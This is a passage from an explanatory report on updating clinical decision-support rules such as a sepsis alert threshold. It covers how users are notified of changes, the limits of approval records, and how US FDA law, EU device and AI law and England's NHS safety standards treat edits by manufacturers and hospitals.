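For the AI's original proposal to raise the sepsis threshold everywhere, C is 8,375 / 8,475, or 98.8%. It is this high because most of the patients counted do not have sepsis. Among patients with sepsis, C is 300 / 400, or 75%, and on the cancer ward it is 18 / 54, or 33%. A team that uses this score should calculate it separately for the patients who matter most. Hatherley adds that high compatibility tends to limit how much an update can improve a model, and that "right" is hard to establish because sepsis has no agreed definition.

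### Telling people without overwhelming them

Ferrario and Hatherley propose giving different people different amounts of detail. Doctors would see a short banner in the triage tool with the date of the update and a sentence such as "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". They could tap once to see which recommendations had changed, for whom and in which direction. Auditors would get the full record.

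The banner would be more useful if it showed whether the threshold went up or down, since a busy doctor may not tap for details. A raised threshold is harder to communicate because the affected patients no longer trigger a warning that could include the notice. The hospital could put the notice next to the risk score in the chart and mention the change at shift handovers.

The obvious objection is that staff ignore frequent notices, just as they ignore frequent alerts. Hatherley had already warned that "update cards", which would summarise each new version, could overload users, and Ferrario and Hatherley accept that telling users everything would be self-defeating. They propose a notice only when an update changes the tool's measurements by more than a set amount:

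|a₀ − a₁| + |b₀ − b₁| + … > ε

Here a and b are measurements such as accuracy or the share of elderly patients the tool recommends for transfer. The subscript 0 marks the value when the hospital started using the tool, 1 marks the value after the update, and ε is the limit. The rule works only if someone chooses the right measurements. If it had used only overall accuracy, the stroke update would probably not have triggered a notice.

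Whether users are notified also depends on the baseline, the earlier version with which each update is compared. Suppose each update raises the share of elderly patients recommended for transfer by 2 percentage points, and users are notified when the change exceeds 5 points. Comparing each version with the previous one would never trigger a notice, however far the tool drifted. Comparing with the original version, as Ferrario and Hatherley propose, would trigger one at the third update and at every update after that, which may lead people to ignore the notices. A better baseline might be the version users were last told about, which would trigger notices at the third and sixth updates.

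Hospitals can also show fewer notices by releasing routine edits together and removing each banner after a few weeks. Nobody has demonstrated that any of this works in a hospital. Ferrario and Hatherley leave testing different notices to future work.

### What a signature can't show

Later in the stroke example, a patient should go to the specialist centre, but a trainee doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps them for monitoring, and the patient gets worse. The vendor can show that the tool stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived, but neither can show that the trainee knew about the change.

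Ferrario and Hatherley want users or their organisations to acknowledge notices, and argue that decisions made afterwards rest on appropriate reliance. This claim is too strong, because people click through notices to get back to their patients, so a click shows only that the notice reached someone's screen. Acknowledgements could even make things less fair by letting a vendor or hospital blame a trainee for a change described in one hastily written sentence.

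Approvals have the same weakness. If Vanderbilt had adopted ChatGPT's suggestion to "exclude" patients on chemotherapy from the vaccine alert, a perfect record could have shown the original wording, high ratings from five experts and two signatures. It would have met any legal duty to document the approval, but it would not have shown that the clinicians and the builder understood "exclude" differently.

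A hospital can get better evidence by asking the clinical approver to write one sentence, in their own words, about who will start or stop getting the alert. The technical approver then compares that sentence with the replay. If a clinician had written "patients on chemotherapy will still get the alert", this comparison would have exposed the misunderstanding before release.

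## What the law requires when a rule changes

If someone raises the threshold of the sepsis warning from 25 to 35, the legal consequences depend mainly on whether the law treats the rule as a medical device and whether a manufacturer or a hospital makes the change. Statutes and regulations are binding. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets them, and a company may depart from the guidance if it still complies with the law.

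### Which rules count as devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
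2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The conditions are binding law, but the FDA's interpretation of them, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is guidance. The agency revised it on January 6, 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. Under this guidance, the FDA classifies software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional, because the alert gives a specific diagnosis or instruction and a nurse with minutes to act has little time to check its basis. The FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias.

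Many other hospital rules fall outside the definition, provided the professional can review their basis:

| Usually not a device | Device |
| --- | --- |
| Warning about a drug allergy | Alert for possible sepsis |
| Flag for low potassium when a doctor orders the heart drug digoxin | Estimate of the risk of digoxin poisoning that recommends the antidote |
| Reminder about breast cancer screening | List of options after a mammogram that doesn't disclose which facts it used |

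Changing the limit on the potassium flag shouldn't turn it into a medical device, because the guidance describes flags whose limits a laboratory or health professional has set in advance.

Changing the time horizon of a prediction could bring software under FDA regulation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA does intend to regulate it. A developer who shortened the time horizon might see this as a technical improvement and not ask a lawyer.

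In the heart example, the software gives only one recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA will use "enforcement discretion", which means it will not enforce the requirements for devices even though the software still counts as one. The agency could change this policy without Congress. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift.

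Critics think the FDA reads the statute too broadly. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, and Senator Bill Cassidy asked it in April 2024 for evidence to justify its reading. In its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, Reason Foundation complains that the FDA gave no clear answer and warns that the agency's caution could delay useful tools. It is fair to dispute the FDA's reading, since the statute's four conditions don't mention urgency. But the sepsis warning is a hard case for the critics, because a nurse can't review the basis of a score built from 66 features, even with unlimited time.

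### When a manufacturer moves the threshold

A manufacturer of FDA-cleared software must file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness. In the earlier replay, changing 25 to 35 made the warning miss 100 of the 400 sepsis cases it had previously found, so that change would probably count as significant.

A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission in advance. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over such plans in 2022. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make each change the plan describes without another submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device have three parts. Here is how a manufacturer might fill them in for the sepsis warning:

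| Part | Question it answers | Hypothetical entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | What may change? | The threshold may move between 20 and 40. The inputs, the message and the audience stay the same. |
| Modification protocol | How will the manufacturer develop, test and release the change? | Replay on at least 10,000 recent patients from three hospitals. The new version must find at least 60% of sepsis cases on every type of ward. Release to one hospital first. |
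| Impact assessment | What good and harm could the change do? | Fewer false alarms, but some patients get antibiotics later. The limit for each ward reduces the risk that one group bears most of the harm. |

Without the words "on every type of ward", an authorised plan would let the manufacturer legally release the dangerous version. The threshold of 35 found 300 of 500 cases, which is exactly 60%, so it would meet an overall limit. It fails the plan as worded because it found only 30% of the cases on the cancer ward. The amended version, which kept the threshold at 25 on the cancer ward, found at least 64% on every ward and would pass.

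According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, which includes an example close to the sepsis warning. Software in an intensive care unit analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer can release a retrained version that raises fewer false alarms, as long as sensitivity doesn't fall. The manufacturer then finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it starts. Offering that prediction needs a new review, however accurate it is, because the plan only covers reducing false alarms.

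The manufacturer must also tell users, in the device's labelling, that a plan exists and which changes it has made under that plan, according to *FDA Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a summary by the consultancy MedDeviceGuide. Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the FDA added a section on version control in December 2024. But a line in a manual is a weak form of notice, because a nurse could work under the new threshold for months without opening the manual.

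Other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in August 2026. It sets out the main elements of a manufacturer's plan and principles for regulators writing their own rules. Al-Faruque (2026) describes both in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. A manufacturer that sells in several countries would benefit if they all accepted the same plan, but the forum can't make law, so each regulator still decides whether to accept it.

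### When a hospital moves it

A hospital that buys a sepsis tool usually chooses its own threshold. If the manufacturer's instructions allow that choice, the hospital is using the product, not changing it. The distinction is less clear when the hospital goes outside the instructions, and even less clear when its own staff wrote the rule.

The FDA's guidance on decision support doesn't discuss rules that hospitals write for their own patients. On its face, the definition of a device depends on what the software is for, so a hospital's own sepsis alert is as much a device as a company's. But the duty to seek clearance applies to products in commercial distribution, and a hospital that never sells its rule can argue that it isn't distributing anything. An older FDA policy also doesn't treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they alter device software solely for use in their own practice.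 That description fits a doctor who adjusts a warning in a small clinic much better than a committee that changes one for 10,000 patients.

The closest court case is favourable to hospitals. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate tests that laboratories design and run themselves, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck it down because it considered such tests a professional service. The ruling didn't concern software, so it gives hospitals only limited support.

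The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) observes that internally developed models frequently fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. This doesn't seem to make academic hospitals feel freer to adopt AI. Rosenstein's *AAMC Responds to HHS RFI on Accelerating Use of AI* summarises a letter in which the Association of American Medical Colleges describes uncertainty as a significant obstacle to adoption.

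Hospitals have at least two binding federal duties, though neither requires a review of the rule change itself. They must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have contributed to it. A federal anti-discrimination rule that took effect in May 2025 also requires hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which decision support tools use characteristics such as age, sex or race, and to reduce any resulting discrimination. A committee that sets separate sepsis thresholds for young and old patients should therefore write down its medical reason.

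Congress may increase the liability of those who edit a rule. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes a discussion draft from March 2026 under which an organisation that "substantially modifies" an AI system may be liable as if it had developed it. If the modification and the original design both contributed to the harm, the injured person could claim the full amount from either party. The draft isn't law, but if something like it passed, hospitals would have a reason to ask vendors to make edits that their own staff now make.

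### Gottlieb's proposal for academic hospitals

Gottlieb argues in a *JAMA Health Forum* opinion piece that Congress should resolve the uncertainty by creating a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. These models would be regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts who spoke to the trade publication *Regulatory Focus* supported the plan (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

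The proposal is appealing because device review suits products that stay the same for years and are used by thousands of people the developers don't know. But a hospital's own model may need a new threshold next month, and its developers work near the nurses who get its warnings. Requiring a federal submission for every significant edit would probably lead hospitals to leave faulty rules uncorrected.

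I think the strongest objection is about ability.

Robert Califf, another former head of the FDA, warned that no American health system could yet validate an algorithm once it was in use (quoted in Stanford Medicine, 2025). That is probably too sweeping, since the San Diego team checked the accuracy of its sepsis warning every two weeks. But many American hospitals don't check the accuracy of their AI tools on their own patients, and a framework that relies on local checks only works if hospitals can do them.

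A second difficulty is that the same software would face different rules depending on who wrote it, though this makes no difference to the patient. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, which wasn't a reply to Gottlieb, recommends one approach for everyone. It objects that vendors of record systems can already deploy AI tools with minimal oversight while other companies go through device review.

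The proposal would also leave out community hospitals, which edit rules too and have fewer people to test them. An academic centre's model usually spreads to other hospitals if it works well, so Congress would have to decide whether lending it to a partner hospital makes it a commercial product.

Gottlieb's business ties are also relevant. In 2025 Healthcare Dive listed him as a partner at a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI, which sells medical AI. It isn't obvious that a lighter route for universities would help such companies, so his ties are little more than a reason to read the details of any bill closely.

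### Generative AI

A tool that writes its advice with a language model raises a problem that a threshold doesn't, because nobody can list in advance everything the tool might write. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, but it is neither law nor guidance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA paper proposes no policy changes and doesn't consider whether its ideas fit the FDA's existing powers.

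The FDA's discussion paper sorts devices by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The first scale runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting under supervision and finally acting alone (Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026)). A sepsis tool that displays a summary of the notes sits low on this scale, one that tells the nurse to start antibiotics sits higher, and one that orders the antibiotics itself sits near the top. An edit to the tool's instructions could therefore move it up the scale even if its model and threshold stay the same.

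The paper's 26 questions also cover testing before release, monitoring afterwards, AI agents, and "device master files" for general-purpose models (Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*). A company such as OpenAI could use a master file to give the FDA confidential details of its model, and a device maker could refer to those details without seeing them. This might help when a supplier changes its model without notice, but only if the supplier had to update the file whenever the model's behaviour changed.

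Patients, providers and manufacturers sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The comments broadly follow the interests of those who wrote them:

- Provider groups want the makers of these tools to answer for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association's position on liability is similar.
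- ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also wants manufacturers to be accountable, and asks for change control plans and supervised trial schemes (Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).
- The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model companies, supports the two scales but wants the FDA to keep them away from software that isn't legally a device (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026)).

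The providers' argument is right about the model itself but weaker for a prompt that the hospital's own builder has rewritten, because the manufacturer may never have seen the new version. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the American market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the question is partly theoretical for now.

### What record-system vendors must disclose

Another set of American rules applies to companies that sell certified health record software. These rules cover any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation, whether or not it is a medical device (Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*). The vendor has to disclose what the tool is for, how it works and what data it uses, and publish a schedule for validating and updating it.

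These disclosures would help a hospital find out whether a vendor has changed a sepsis model, but they don't require anyone to approve the change. They cover only tools that the record vendor supplies, so a model the hospital built itself is exempt (HIT Consultant (2025)).

In December 2025 the health department proposed to abolish the requirement. It stays in force unless a final rule removes it. A specialist quoted in Digital Health Insights points out that it had applied for a short time and that the government hadn't actively enforced it. According to the Regulatory Review article, abolition would still leave a gap, because many of the tools concerned get no FDA review either. A hospital that values the information can ask for it in the contract, which would apply even if the rule changed.

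### The European Union

European law treats more decision rules as medical devices than US law does. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. An American hospital can usually treat software that gives the same warnings as outside device law.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, which is binding and has applied since 2021, a person who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations. A hospital may make, modify and use its own devices under lighter conditions, but it can't pass them to another legal entity. It must have a suitable quality system, document the design, and review experience from clinical use. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, which could be difficult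 for a sepsis warning because many companies sell one.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI-based medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. A sepsis model would normally be high-risk. The Act became law in August 2024. Its requirements for these devices were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to August 2, 2028.

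The Act requires a new assessment for a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. (The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.) If the provider described a threshold range in the original assessment and tested it, moving the threshold within that range isn't a substantial modification. The Act explicitly treats planned changes the same way in systems that continue to learn after release. This resembles the American change control plan.

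A hospital is normally a "deployer", a user with limited duties. It becomes the legal provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or gives another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Three edits to a purchased sepsis model show how this might work:

| Hospital's edit | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Moves the threshold within the range in the instructions | The hospital remains a deployer. |
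| Retrains the model on its own patients, which the provider neither planned nor assessed | The hospital probably becomes the provider if the change affects compliance, for example by making the model less accurate. |
| Uses the sepsis score to decide who gets an intensive care bed | The purpose has changed, so the hospital probably becomes the provider. |

Becoming the provider would place a heavy burden on the hospital, which would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a new assessment. The original company would no longer be the provider of that version, but it would generally have to share the information the hospital needs. The burden could discourage hospitals from repairing a model that does badly on their patients, but the alternative would be to hold a company responsible for software that someone else had rewritten.

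Under the Act, switching a model off doesn't put a hospital in this position. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

Logging and human oversight are also compulsory. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short, since a family may ask about a missing warning a year after a death. The logs also don't replace a change record, because they show what the system did but not why someone edited it. The Act's oversight requirements specifically mention automation bias. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the hospital must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

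The Act is less clear about AI-generated rules that run as ordinary code. Its preamble excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined, so an "if, then" rule written by a pharmacist is not AI under the Act. The preamble doesn't settle whether a rule that a language model drafted and a pharmacist approved is also excluded. The Medical Device Regulation can apply to both kinds of rule.

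### The United Kingdom

England's rules focus on who is responsible for safety. Two NHS standards apply to health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Their legal basis is the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and the NHS treats them as mandatory. They apply in addition to device law and also cover software that isn't a device.

Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in managing risk. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways in which the software could contribute to harming a patient. An entry for the raised sepsis threshold might look like this:

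| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | A cancer patient with sepsis gets no warning |
| Cause | Chemotherapy hides signs of infection, so the score stays below 35 |
| Possible harm | Late antibiotics and death |
| Risk before controls | High: the replay found 36 such patients among 1,000 |
| Control | Keep the threshold at 25 on the cancer ward |
| Evidence that the control works | In the replay, the ward's sensitivity stayed at 90% |
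| Remaining risk | A cancer patient on another ward still has a threshold of 35 |

Unlike a change record, which is organised by edit, a hazard log is organised by the harm that an edit could cause. Whoever writes the log has to ask what could go wrong. The last line of this entry shows that some cancer patients are outside the cancer ward, a problem that the replay by ward had missed.

In England, when a manufacturer changes its product, its safety officer reassesses the hazards and passes the results to the hospital. When a hospital changes a setting, its own safety officer reassesses the hazards. A hospital that writes a rule itself is in effect also the manufacturer and should meet both standards. This makes England's position on rules written by hospitals much clearer than America's. The weakness is that the officer works for the organisation whose software they are assessing, and may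 be under pressure to approve it.

### The regimes compared

The table covers edits that matter to patients, such as the change from 25 to 35. The EU entries combine the Medical Device Regulation, which applies now, with AI Act requirements that will apply later.

| Regime | Status | Who must approve | Testing | Records | Who must be told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, device manufacturer | Binding law, with guidance on change plans | FDA, unless an authorised plan covers the edit | As set out in the submission or plan | Design and change records | Users, through labelling |
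| US, hospital's own rule | Unclear whether device law applies | No clear federal requirement | Reasonable efforts to find discrimination | No specific federal duty for edits | No specific duty for edits |
| US, vendor of certified records | Binding, but the government has proposed abolition | Nobody outside the company | The vendor discloses its validation | Current description of the tool | Hospitals that use the tool |
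| US, generative AI paper | Discussion only | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty |
| IMDRF change plans | Guidance for regulators | Each national regulator decides | As set out in the plan | As set out in the plan | Each national regulator decides |
| EU, manufacturer | Binding | An outside assessment body, for a substantial modification | New assessment, unless the original one covered the edit | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Hospitals, through the instructions |
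| EU, hospital | Binding | Nobody outside, for a planned setting; an assessment body, if the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system | Monitoring in use; full assessment if it becomes the provider | Logs for at least six months | The provider and the authorities, if the system presents a risk |
| England, manufacturer or hospital | Mandatory NHS standards | The organisation's clinical safety officer | Hazard assessment and proof that controls work | Hazard log and safety report | The hospital, when the manufacturer makes the edit |
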